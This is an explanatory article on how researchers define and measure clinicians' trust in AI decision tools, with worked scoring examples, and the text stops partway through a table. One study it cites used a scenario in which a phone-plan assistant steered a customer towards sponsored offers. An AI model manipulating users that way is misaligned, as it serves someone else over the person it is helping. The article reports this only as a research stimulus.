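# Clinicians' trust in AI systems: how it is measured and how helping to debias a model changes it

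## What does it mean for a clinician to trust an AI system?

Research on clinicians' trust in AI examines how much doctors, nurses and other health workers trust the software that helps them make decisions about patients, what shapes that trust, and whether the software deserves it. The research spans medicine, computing and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It grew out of studies of automation in industry and transport. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) dates the first study centred on trust in automation to 1987, when Muir modelled how people adjust their reliance on decision aids. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. A few experiments also test whether trust changes when clinicians help to correct bias in the data behind a tool.

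### The tools clinicians use

A decision support tool is software that gives a clinician a prediction, a diagnosis or a recommendation about a patient. Early versions applied fixed rules, such as alerting the clinician when a prescription combined two drugs that interact badly. Newer ones learn from data. Many of the tools clinicians encounter in 2026 are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply.

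The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% named at least one way they used AI in their practice. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

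Records from OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information, show the same growth. Its monthly US users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of their queries concerned clinical decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026). Heavy use is weak evidence of quality. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients did better, and three of them work for OpenEvidence, as the French-language site iamedicale notes in *OpenEvidence* (2026). Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of the questions fell outside the physician's own field, where a wrong answer is hardest to spot. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, add that evaluators have tested such tools largely on hypothetical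 or exam-style questions, while physicians ask them millions of real ones each week.

### A model that predicts diabetes

In *Explanatory Debiasing*, Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts the onset of type 2 diabetes. They started from 4,303 patient records, each with 17 predictor variables, such as age, body mass index, plasma glucose, cholesterol, smoking and family history, and one target variable, the diabetes outcome. Such records are the model's training data. A learning program searches them for patterns that link the 17 variables to the outcome and produces the model from those patterns, so nobody writes its rules by hand. When a clinician enters the 17 values for a new patient, the model returns a prediction. The learning method, LightGBM, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so a clinician cannot easily trace a single prediction by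 eye.

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Developers should compute it on records they kept out of training, because a model can do well on training records by memorising them. The diabetes model had an accuracy of 93%.

An accuracy of 93% can be misleading. If 7 people in 100 had diabetes, a program that answered "no" for everybody would also be 93% accurate, but it would miss every case. An average can also hide lower accuracy for one group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients are under 60 and 100 are older, and the model is right for 95% of the younger group and 75% of the older one. It is right for 930 patients (855 + 75), or 93% overall, but wrong for one in four older patients. Such gaps often start in the training data. When some groups contribute too few records, a flaw known as representation bias, the model has little data from which to learn their patterns and tends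 to be less accurate for them. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example of a skin-disease model that was trained mainly on pictures of lighter skin and performs poorly on darker skin.

### Trust as an attitude

Most of this literature takes its definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an engineering paper that discusses autopilots, ships and paper mills. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when they are uncertain and vulnerable. For example, a family doctor who runs the diabetes model on a 45-year-old patient has the goal of catching the disease early. She is uncertain because she cannot yet know whether he will develop it. They are both vulnerable because, if the model misses his case, he may go untreated and she will answer for it. If a blood test had already settled the matter, she would not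 need to trust the model.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, which is one step in a chain they borrow from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in an influential 1995 article on trust in organisations, instead defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. In *Trust Us*, a conference paper that compares the two definitions, a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive. The family doctor might thus be willing to hand out a diet leaflet on the model's recommendation but not to prescribe a drug, even though her attitude to the model is the same in both cases. The definition matters in practice because two questionnaires labelled "trust" can measure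 different steps in the chain.

Lee and See also say that the attitude rests on performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the tool does and how well it has done it so far. Process is how the tool works and whether its method suits the task. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the clinician is using it for that. Training data belongs mostly under process, and some clinicians care about it a good deal. *Trust in Clinical AI* (Browne, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews in which pathologists wanted to know how many cases, and what kinds, an algorithm had learned from. They treated this much like the question of where a colleague had trained.

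### Trustworthiness, reliance and acceptance

Trustworthiness is how far a tool deserves trust, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, lists what a hospital should want to see before it deploys a model: predicted probabilities that match real outcomes, results broken down by patient group, and a visible rise in the model's stated uncertainty when patients differ from those in the training data. None of this evidence comes from asking clinicians how they feel. Wong and colleagues observe that computer scientists mostly assess actual trustworthiness, that specialists in human-computer interaction mostly assess the trustworthiness users perceive, and that the two sets of results are hard to compare for the same task.

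Reliance is behaviour, meaning what a person does with an AI system's advice. Browne and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean asking a system for its recommendation, and call following that recommendation compliance. The broader sense of reliance includes both.

A clinician's reliance on a model may not match their trust in it. Suppose a nurse at a practice that runs the diabetes model has seen it miss several patients and thinks poorly of it. She still orders a blood test for every patient it flags, because the practice's protocol requires one, so she relies on the model without trusting it. A doctor at the same practice has a high opinion of the model, but his appointments last ten minutes and he would have to look up half of the 17 values, so he decides without it. Someone who read only the practice's computer logs would wrongly conclude that the nurse trusts the model and the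 doctor does not. Lee and See described the doctor's situation among machine operators, who may trust a system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. Workload and confidence in one's own skill can also change reliance without changing trust.

Acceptance is the willingness to use a tool in one's practice. A clinician can accept a tool and still check everything it produces. BoneXpert, for example, automates a task that radiologists used to do themselves, estimating a child's bone age from an X-ray. Browne and colleagues cite figures showing that 82% of the radiologists who use it still assess the images to some degree. Surveys often blur acceptance and trust. When the AMA asked physicians which attributes would help them adopt AI tools, 88% rated validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted entity as important. The AMA printed this result under a heading about building trust,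 although the question was about adoption.

### AI in general, one tool, one recommendation

A physician may also hold one attitude to AI in medicine generally, another to the diabetes model, and a third to the model's prediction for the patient in front of her. The AMA asked about the general attitude when it found that 76% of physicians saw AI tools as an advantage in caring for patients. A physician in that majority could still think the diabetes model worthless. She could also think well of the model but doubt its prediction for a 24-year-old patient, because she knows that few people of that age were in the training data. Lee and See would call her trust in this second case highly specific, because it changes with what the tool can do in a given function and at a given moment. Less specific trust applies to the system as a whole.

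The evidence that the general attitude predicts the others is poor. Lee and See found no reliable relationship in the literature between people's trust in others generally and their trust in particular individuals. They also report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who gave participants a questionnaire on complacency towards automation. In one condition, the complacent participants caught 53.4% of the machine's failures, against 18.7% for the others, although one would expect complacent people to miss more.

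Browne and colleagues, following Hoff and Bashir, sort trust by its source. Part of it comes from the person's disposition, part from the situation, such as the workload or the difficulty of the case, and part is learned, both from what the person heard about the tool before using it and from using it. When a trust score rises during an experiment, researchers are usually interested in the learned part.

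### Overtrust, undertrust and calibration

More trust is not always better. Clinicians can trust a tool more than its performance warrants (overtrust) or less (undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust). Calibration is the match between trust and performance. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against the tool's capability, with overtrust above the line and undertrust below it. As a medical example of undertrust, Wong and colleagues describe clinicians who override medication warnings because so many of them are pointless. Their example of overtrust is radiologists whose reading suffers because they rely too heavily on software that marks suspicious areas. Kelly instead uses "calibration" for a property of the model alone. A model is calibrated in that sense if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 develop the disease.

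Researchers cannot observe overtrust directly, but they can sort decisions by whether the advice was right and whether the clinician followed it. Here are invented figures for a doctor who uses the diabetes model for 100 patients. The model is right for 93 of them.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | 88 patients (appropriate reliance) | 5 patients (too little reliance) |
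| **Advice is wrong** | 4 patients (too much reliance) | 3 patients (appropriate reliance) |

The doctor acted appropriately for 91 patients. She caught three of the model's errors but added five of her own, so she would have done slightly better by following it every time. Scepticism helps only when it is directed at cases the model gets wrong. The table also shows that a single mistake is weak evidence about a doctor's trust, because someone whose trust in a 93% accurate model is perfectly calibrated will still sometimes follow wrong advice.

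Two experiments concern the bottom row. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues in Lahore, in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases with access to an AI. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate its answers. Half had access to accurate suggestions throughout and averaged 84.9% on a score for diagnostic reasoning. The other half, for whom the researchers had planted errors in three suggestions, averaged 73.3%. In a larger American study from 2023, Jabbour and colleagues showed systematically biased AI predictions to 457 clinicians who were judging cases of acute respiratory failure, and their diagnostic accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below its unaided level. These findings suggest that wrong advice misled some clinicians, but they measure performance and don't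 show how much those clinicians trusted the tool.

### Three statistical terms

Trust questionnaires consist mostly of Likert items. A Likert item is a statement or question with an ordered set of answers, often five or seven, which researchers turn into numbers. For example, the AMA asked physicians to rate AI's likely effect on diagnostic ability from 1 ("very harmful") to 5 ("very helpful").

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures move together. If clinicians with higher trust scores tend to follow a tool's advice more often, the correlation is positive, but this does not establish whether one causes the other or something else causes both.

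A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A statistically significant effect can still be small, and a real effect can easily fail to reach significance in a study with a few dozen participants.

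## Which questionnaires are used, and what do they ask?

Researchers usually measure clinicians' trust in a tool by asking them about it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which explicitly measured trust. Of those 57, 41 relied on self-reports, mostly survey answers. Interviews, records of behaviour and measures of calibration were less common.

A trust questionnaire, or scale, is a set of Likert items whose answers researchers add up or average into a score. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 30 separate scales for aspects of trust in technology, but researchers most often wrote their own questions instead, and many used just one. The choice of scale affects the result because the score depends on what the items cover, so a doctor with the same opinion of a tool can get a high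 score on one scale and a middling score on another.

### The Trust in Automation Scale

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, often called the Jian scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It predates today's AI and is not specific to medicine. Its designers took words that people link with trust in machines and grouped them by similarity, using a statistical method called cluster analysis. They found one cluster around trust and another around distrust, and drew 12 statements from the two. Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

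Jian and colleagues regarded trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension. This assumption allows researchers to average all 12 answers, although later analyses suggest that trust and distrust are separate but related.

Some of the statements are about performance in Lee and See's sense, such as whether the system is reliable. Others are closer to purpose, such as whether it has integrity or is deceptive. The last statement, "I am familiar with the system", has little to do with trust, since a nurse can be very familiar with a bad tool. It had the weakest link with the rest of the scale in McGrath and colleagues' data.

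McGrath and colleagues tested the scale in four studies with 902 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read a short story about using an AI application and then rated the application. The applications were a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan, a flight-booking app and an app for medical diagnosis. Only 90 people read about the diagnosis app, and the researchers did not set out to recruit clinicians. As a rough guide, the diagnosis app's average rating was 4.66 when the story described it as performing well and 2.66 when it performed badly.

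### Scoring one doctor's answers

Suppose the family doctor who uses the diabetes model fills in the scale, which runs from 1 to 7. Her answers here are invented. Before averaging them, the researcher has to reverse the five distrust items by subtracting each answer from 8, so that a higher number always means more trust.

| Statement, shortened | Her answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deceptive (reversed) | 1 | 7 |
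| 2. Underhanded (reversed) | 1 | 7 |
| 3. I am suspicious of it (reversed) | 4 | 4 |
| 4. I am wary of it (reversed) | 5 | 3 |
| 5. Harmful outcome (reversed) | 3 | 5 |
| 6. I am confident in it | 5 | 5 |
| 7. Provides security | 3 | 3 |
| 8. Has integrity | 4 | 4 |
| 9. Dependable | 5 | 5 |
| 10. Reliable | 5 | 5 |
| 11. I can trust it | 5 | 5 |
| 12. I am familiar with it | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **43** | **55** |

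Her trust score is 55 ÷ 12, or 4.58, a little above the midpoint of 4. A researcher who forgot the reversal would get 43 ÷ 12, or 3.58, and place her below the midpoint. Her answers also differ in ways the average doesn't show. She is sure that nobody designed the model to fool her and fairly confident in its predictions, but still wary of it.

Researchers often shorten the scale because 12 items are too many to answer repeatedly during a task. In *Trust in Prediction Models*, Ooge and Verbert (2021) used four of the scale's statements to track people's trust across eight successive views of a food-price forecast. The adapted statements were about being suspicious of the prediction model's outputs, being confident in the model, being able to trust it, and finding it deceptive. They scored each from 0 to 6, reversed the scores for suspicion and deception, and added the results for a total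 between 0 and 24. Only four people took part, all working in food and agriculture, so the study was a trial of the method and too small to show much about how the short version performs.

On those four statements the doctor scores 3 for suspicion, 4 for confidence, 4 for trust and 6 for deceptiveness, a total of 17 out of 24. That is 71% of the way up the possible range, compared with 60% on the full scale. Her four-item score is higher because it leaves out her wariness, her doubts about security and her unfamiliarity with the model, which all lowered her average on the full scale.

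The difference matters more when researchers are looking for change. Suppose the doctor spends an afternoon correcting the model's training data and then answers again. Her familiarity rises from 2 to 5 and her wariness falls from 5 to 3, while her other ten answers stay the same. Her total on the full scale rises from 55 to 60, and her average from 4.58 to 5.00, but her total on the four items stays at 17. A researcher using the full scale would report that her trust grew, while one using the four items would report that it did not. Three of the five extra points come from the familiarity item, which would probably rise after an afternoon with any software.

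### The 2025 short form

McGrath and colleagues produced a three-item version of the scale. They checked how closely each of the 12 statements correlated with the total of the others, how removing it affected the scale's consistency, and how well it predicted people's intention to follow the system's recommendations. They kept the three strongest, items 6, 10 and 11 in the table above, which concern confidence in the system, its reliability and whether the respondent can trust it. Respondents rate each item from 1 to 7, and the score is the average. In the last two studies, about half the participants answered this version and the others the full scale.

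The doctor rated all three statements 5, so her short-form score is 5.00. It would still be 5.00 after her afternoon with the training data.

All three items are positively worded, and none mentions integrity or harm. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that people put performance first when they judge an AI. The omission could matter in research on bias, because a clinician might consider a model accurate overall but unfair to some of her patients. Scores on the short form can still reflect such concerns, even though no item covers fairness. People gave lower scores to a phone-plan assistant that had steered the customer towards sponsored offers.

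### Scales that include understanding

Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire also dates from 2000 and divides trust more finely. *Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025) lists its five components as perceived reliability, perceived technical competence, perceived understanding, confidence and personal attachment. Each component has five questions, for a total of 25. Madsen and Gregor arrived at the components through the Nominal Group Technique, a structured group exercise, and compared them with earlier research on trust.

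Two of these components, understanding and attachment, have no real counterpart in the Jian scale. Larasati and colleagues give an example of an understanding item, in which respondents agree that they know what the system will do next time because they understand how it behaves. With such items, a nurse who feels she understands the model after helping to debias it will score higher on trust, even if she expects no more of its predictions than before. If the researchers then compare trust with perceived understanding, the two measures will partly overlap because the trust score already includes items about understanding.

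The two questionnaires also define trust differently. Ooge and Verbert note that Madsen and Gregor's definition includes a willingness to act on the system's advice, which the Jian scale leaves out. Larasati and colleagues built a 16-item scale because they found none designed for people without expertise in AI. They developed it around medical support systems that predict cancer and other health risks, but it is intended for members of the public.

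Hoffman and colleagues assembled an eight-item scale for people who use explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their outputs. Much of the scale is based on work by Cahour and Forzy, who studied drivers' trust in a cruise control system and asked about their confidence in the device and its predictability, reliability and efficiency. *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* adapted the eight items to AI Med Predict, a tool that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Respondents rated each item on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One item combines two statements, that the respondent has confidence in the tool and feels it works well. A doctor who has seen the tool work well in another hospital but lacks confidence in it on her own ward has no good way to answer.

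The sepsis researchers then ran a factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike. The first four trust items formed a group, and the researchers dropped the other four. Their trust score therefore uses only half of Hoffman's scale, which someone who saw only the citation would not know.

The names attached to a scale can also mislead in other ways. In *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 550 nurses at five hospitals in the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou. They measured trust with eight items that they credit to Calhoun and Merritt, rated from 1 to 5, and the nurses averaged 2.61. The sample item, "I would rely on AI without hesitation", is about AI in general and what the nurse would do, but a careful nurse might trust a tool a great deal and still hesitate. The paper gives the range of total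 scores as 5 to 40, although the lowest possible total is 8. It also credits Madsen and Gregor with a six-item scale of uncertainty about AI, which does not match the 25-question trust scale that Larasati and colleagues describe.

### TrAAIT, a scale built with clinicians

In *Theory of trust and acceptance of artificial intelligence technology (TrAAIT)*, Stevens and Stetson (2023) developed a trust scale for clinicians at an urban cancer centre. The development sample was 93 physicians, nurses and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners), all of whom used an AI-based communication application. They then checked the questionnaire on 73 clinicians who used a commercial speech-to-text program to write notes in patients' records. The final version has 20 items, rated on a five-point scale, and takes about five minutes to complete.

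In TrAAIT's model, a clinician's trust in a particular AI system depends on believing that its information is credible, that it performs reliably and that it is worth using. Trust then influences acceptance of the system and the clinician's attitude towards AI in general. Stevens and Stetson also tested what might strengthen or weaken these links, and found that the organisation's assurances, how long the clinician had used the application and the clinician's age all had an effect. TrAAIT improves on surveys that blur trust and acceptance by separating the two. But the clinicians answered all the questions in one sitting, so the study cannot show that trust came before acceptance.

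A later application shows what the three beliefs contain. Levy, Stevens and Chimonas, in a 2025 abstract in *JCO Oncology Practice*, cut TrAAIT to 11 questions and used it on Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant, at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Of 322 clinicians and other staff with access, 137 replied. On a scale from 1 to 5, where the researchers counted 3 as acceptable, the averages were:

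| Part of the questionnaire | What it covers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Information credibility | Timeliness, accuracy and quality of information, and satisfaction with it | 3.71 |
| System performance | Reliability and adaptability | 3.51 |
| Application value | Ease of use and usefulness | 3.99 |
| Overall trust | The three parts above, combined | 3.74 |
| Acceptance | Willingness and likelihood of use | 4.28 |

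TrAAIT therefore counts ease of use towards trust. In this survey, application value scored highest of the three parts, and the average without it would have been 3.61. Including it made little difference here, but it could make a large difference for a tool with a pleasant interface and poor predictions. Jian's scale has no item on convenience, so an accurate model that is awkward to use might do better on that scale than on TrAAIT.

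None of the three tools behind these figures predicted disease or recommended treatment. Staff at Memorial Sloan Kettering used Copilot mainly to summarise meetings, draft slides and write emails. A mistake in an email can embarrass the sender but rarely puts a patient at risk, and risk is part of what makes trust necessary in Lee and See's definition. Levy and colleagues think the same method could work for clinical prediction models, but this has not been tried.

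No new trust scale built for clinicians and tested on them appears to have followed TrAAIT in 2025 or 2026. Several recent scales for nurses measure related concepts. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale for Nurses* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers what nurses know and can do. *Development of the nursing artificial intelligence readiness scale for nursing students* (Akçoban, Koca and Berşe, 2026) presents a measure of readiness tested on 416 students in Türkiye. *Measuring Positive and Negative Attitudes Associated With the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an existing attitude scale for nurses in China.

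### Scales for patients and scales of perception

The most carefully documented new trust scale in health is for the public. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, wanted to measure a person's trust in one piece of advice when they receive it. They objected to general scales partly because a person asking an AI about symptoms can hardly judge whether "the system behaves in an underhanded manner", an item from Jian's scale.

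Kopka and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 to write 60 candidate items from their definitions of trust and distrust. Software removed items that were too similar or that did not group consistently, leaving 28. Ten experts rated these for relevance and representativeness, which reduced the list to ten. After 30 laypeople checked the wording, 385 people in the UK used the scale. Each read one of 27 descriptions of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and care at home. They then saw an AI's advice, chose again, and rated the advice.

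Five of the ten items measure trust and five measure distrust, and each set covers both expectations and feelings. One trust item is about whether the advice will help the person make good health decisions, and another is about feeling comfortable following it. One distrust item mentions health risks, and another is "I feel tense about taking the AI's advice into account." Respondents rate each item from 1 to 5. The short form keeps two items from each set.

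Kopka and colleagues, unlike the designers of the 12-item Jian scale, recommend reporting trust and distrust separately. The family doctor's seven trust items on that scale average 4.14, and her five distrust items average 2.80 before reverse-scoring. If a debiasing session made her less suspicious but no more confident, separate scores would show that only her distrust had changed.

TAIGHA would need adapting before anyone used it with physicians, because its items assume that readers are getting advice about their own health. A physician weighs advice for someone else and has the training to check it. Feeling tense may also mean something different to an emergency doctor than to a patient at home.

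The Shinners Artificial Intelligence Perception questionnaire (SHAIP) measures health workers' attitudes to AI in general rather than their trust in a particular tool. *Exploring healthcare professionals' perceptions of artificial intelligence* (Shinners, Grace and colleagues, 2022) describes its use with 252 professionals in a regional health district in Australia. Its ten items fall into two groups, one about AI's impact on the profession and one about how prepared people feel for it. Preparedness scores were low in every discipline, a finding that is useful to a hospital planning a training course.

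Some researchers combine instruments to treat perception and trust as separate concepts. *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners* (2026) took its concept of perception from SHAIP and its concept of trust partly from work based on TrAAIT. Others include trust in a broader total score. *Development and Validation of a Questionnaire to Assess the Radiologists’ Views* (2024) presents ATRAI-14, whose 14 questions cover familiarity, trust, prospects for implementation, and hopes and fears. Two radiologists with the same total score could therefore answer the trust questions very differently.

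### Questions written for one study

Many researchers write their own questions, which can fit a clinical task much more closely than Jian's. In *Factors Associated With Professionals’ Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening* (2026), professionals who assess autism watched videos, judged the risk themselves, and then answered a single question rating their trust in the AI's decision on that case from 1 to 7. The researchers had piloted the questions on two people. Scharowski et al. (2025) warn that home-made questionnaires and single questions usually haven't been through the checks that published scales have, and that researchers often use them in only one study, which makes results hard to compare.

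In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured trust with three questions. They showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 fictional patients each, with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation for each patient. After accepting or rejecting the recommendation, the clinicians rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it, and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of these ratings. In Lee and See's chain, the first question concerns an attitude, the second a belief and the third an intention. The researchers also recorded each decision and found that the clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations, which the trust scores alone would not have shown.

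The acute care survey by Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, shows what questions written by researchers themselves can find and how easily they can go wrong. Between February and April 2025, 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta completed the survey. Most worked in intensive care (39) or emergency departments (13), and 35 had never used AI in their clinical work. The researchers asked how far they would trust AI recommendations for four types of patient, and counted everyone who chose "somewhat trust" or "strongly trust".

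| Patient | Clinicians who trusted the AI |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a general ward | 43 of 57 (75%) |
| Deteriorating, on a general ward | 27 of 57 (47%) |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 25 of 57 (44%) |
| In the emergency department, condition not yet identified | 25 of 57 (44%) |

The difference between the stable patient and each of the other three was statistically significant, but those three did not differ significantly from one another. The 12-item scale would not have shown this pattern, because respondents can only rate "the system" as dependable in general and cannot limit that answer to patients who are not very ill.

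The reason trust fell is less certain. The questions named no particular tool, so each clinician had to imagine one. Some may have believed that AI is less accurate for very sick patients. Others may have thought it equally accurate but been less willing to accept an error that could kill someone, in which case their attitude stayed the same and only the perceived risk changed. In interviews, five doctors and advanced practice providers also worked through a case of septic shock. They were sceptical of using AI for routine first steps, such as giving initial fluids, and more open to it for harder decisions later, such as choosing drugs to raise blood pressure. Five people are too few to draw a firm conclusion from, but their answers do not fit a simple rule that clinicians trust AI less when patients are sicker.

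Darla and colleagues also formed a three-item trust scale from agreement with general statements. The items were that AI provides reliable insights (47% agreed), that AI complements clinical expertise, and that understanding an AI's outputs increases trust (79% agreed). The last item is a belief about where trust comes from, so a clinician who distrusts every AI she has used could still strongly agree with it. The reliability item also belonged to a separate six-item scale of "AI perception", so the two scales were bound to correlate to some extent.

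### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Made for | Items and answers | What the answers concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Automation Scale | Users of any automated system | 12, rated 1–7, averaged after reversing 5 | Trust and distrust of one system |
| Short form by McGrath and colleagues | Studies that measure trust repeatedly | 3, rated 1–7, averaged | Confidence, reliability and trust |
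| Four-item version by Ooge and Verbert | Users of a prediction model | 4, rated 0–6, added up to 24 | Suspicion, confidence, trust and deceptiveness |
| Madsen and Gregor's scale | Users of computer systems | 25, in five groups | Reliability, competence, understanding, confidence and attachment |
| Hoffman's scale | Users of explainable AI | 8, rated 1–5; the sepsis study kept 4 | Confidence in one tool and how well it works |
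| Scale used by Liu and colleagues | People's trust in AI generally | 8, rated 1–5 | AI in general, including readiness to rely on it |
| TrAAIT | Clinicians | 20, rated 1–5 | Credibility, performance and value of one system; acceptance; general stance |
| TAIGHA | The public | 10, rated 1–5, trust and distrust reported separately | One piece of health advice |
| SHAIP | Health professionals | 10, in two groups | AI's impact on the profession and preparedness for it |
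| Questions by Choudhury and colleagues | Nurses and physicians in one experiment | 3, rated 1–7, averaged | Trust, transparency and likelihood of acting, for one recommendation |
| Patient questions by Darla and colleagues | Acute care clinicians in one survey | 4, reported as the share who trust | AI recommendations for four sorts of patient |

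## Do the scores measure trust?

Researchers judge a questionnaire by its reliability, which is how consistently its items measure the same thing, and its validity, which is whether they measure what the researchers mean to measure. A blood pressure monitor that always reads 20 points too high is reliable but not valid. A trust questionnaire has the same weakness if clinicians answer its items consistently but are reporting how much they like the software instead of how much they trust it.

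### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

Larasati and colleagues describe two ways to check reliability. In a test-retest check, the same people answer the questionnaire twice under the same conditions. This is awkward for trust, because a clinician's trust in a tool may really have changed between the two sittings. Most studies therefore check internal consistency, which needs only one sitting. It is high when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

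α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total scores)

Here k is the number of items. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it is large when people's answers differ a lot. In an invented example, four clinicians rate the diabetes model on the three-item short form of the Trust in Automation Scale.

| | Confident in it | Reliable | Can trust it | Total |
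|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Clinician B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Clinician C | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Clinician D | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| **Mean** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| **Variance** | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 11.5 |

The item variances add up to 4.5 and the variance of the totals is 11.5, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 4.5 ÷ 11.5), or 0.91. If the answers to the three items were unrelated, the variance of the totals would also be 4.5, and alpha would be 0. The variance of the totals is larger because the answers rise and fall together.

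Trust questionnaires usually score well on internal consistency. Kopka and colleagues counted anything above 0.75 as acceptable, and the trust items of their TAIGHA scale reached 0.94. Liu and colleagues found an alpha of 0.944 when they gave an existing scale to nurses, compared with 0.869 in its original validation. The short form by McGrath and colleagues reached 0.97.

### Why a high alpha does not prove validity

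If the four clinicians had given the same answers to three questions about how attractive the screen looks, alpha would still be 0.91, because the formula uses only the numbers.

A high alpha doesn't prove that the items measure one thing. When all items have the same variance, alpha equals kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. For example, a 12-item questionnaire might have six items about trust and six about workload, with items correlating at 0.6 within each set and not at all between the sets. The average correlation over all 66 pairs is 0.27, which gives an alpha of 0.82. A researcher who looked only at alpha might add up all 12 answers, although the total would mix trust with workload.

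Alpha can also be high because the items nearly repeat one another. With three items, an alpha of 0.97 requires an average correlation of about 0.92, so the second and third questions add very little to the first. Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that the high correlations between their own items suggest their measure leaves out some facets of trust.

Some consistent scales predict poorly. Madsen and Gregor's 25-question scale had an alpha above 0.94, but Larasati and colleagues describe it as having poor criterion validity, meaning a poor relationship with an outcome it should predict. Choudhury and colleagues asked nurses and physicians three general questions about AI before showing them any patients. The answers had an alpha of 0.938, but after the researchers allowed for other characteristics, including intention to use AI, this general score had no clear relationship with trust in the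 individual recommendations.

### Evidence for validity

Researchers can't observe a clinician's trust directly, so they need indirect evidence that a score measures it. Kopka and colleagues collected several kinds for TAIGHA. For content validity, which concerns whether the items suit the concept, they kept only items that at least nine of their ten experts judged relevant. For construct validity, they checked whether scores related to other measures as theory predicts. TAIGHA's trust score correlated at 0.67 with the Trust in Automation Scale, which is meant to measure something similar. It correlated at only 0.19 with a questionnaire on how smoothly people felt they were reading and at 0.13 with one on confidence in their own abilities. For criterion validity, they compared scores with what people did.

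Another check is to change the tool and see whether the scores change. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed 1,485 people in the United States a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, with one system working well and the other failing. On the trust items of the Trust in Automation Scale, a chatbot that answered simple questions correctly averaged 4.57 out of 7, while one that claimed 50 was bigger than 5,000 averaged 2.00. The scale can detect a difference this large. Correcting some of a model's training data would probably make a much subtler difference, and the study gives little indication of whether the scale would detect it.

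Researchers also use factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying influences, or factors, that could account for the correlations between items. If nurses who find a model dependable also tend to find it reliable, a single factor may account for both answers. An item's loading is the strength of its link with a factor. In an exploratory analysis, researchers look for groups of items without fixing them in advance. In a confirmatory analysis, they specify the groups first and test how well this grouping reproduces the actual correlations. In both cases, researchers choose names for the factors based on the items' content, so the analysis can show that some items belong together but not that they measure trust.

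### Are trust and distrust one dimension or two?

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as a single dimension because people's ratings of the two were almost perfectly negatively correlated (−0.95 to −0.96). In the video experiment the correlation was −0.70. Scharowski and colleagues then used three common fit indices to compare a one-factor model of all 12 items with a model that had separate factors for trust and distrust.

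| Index | Good fit | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
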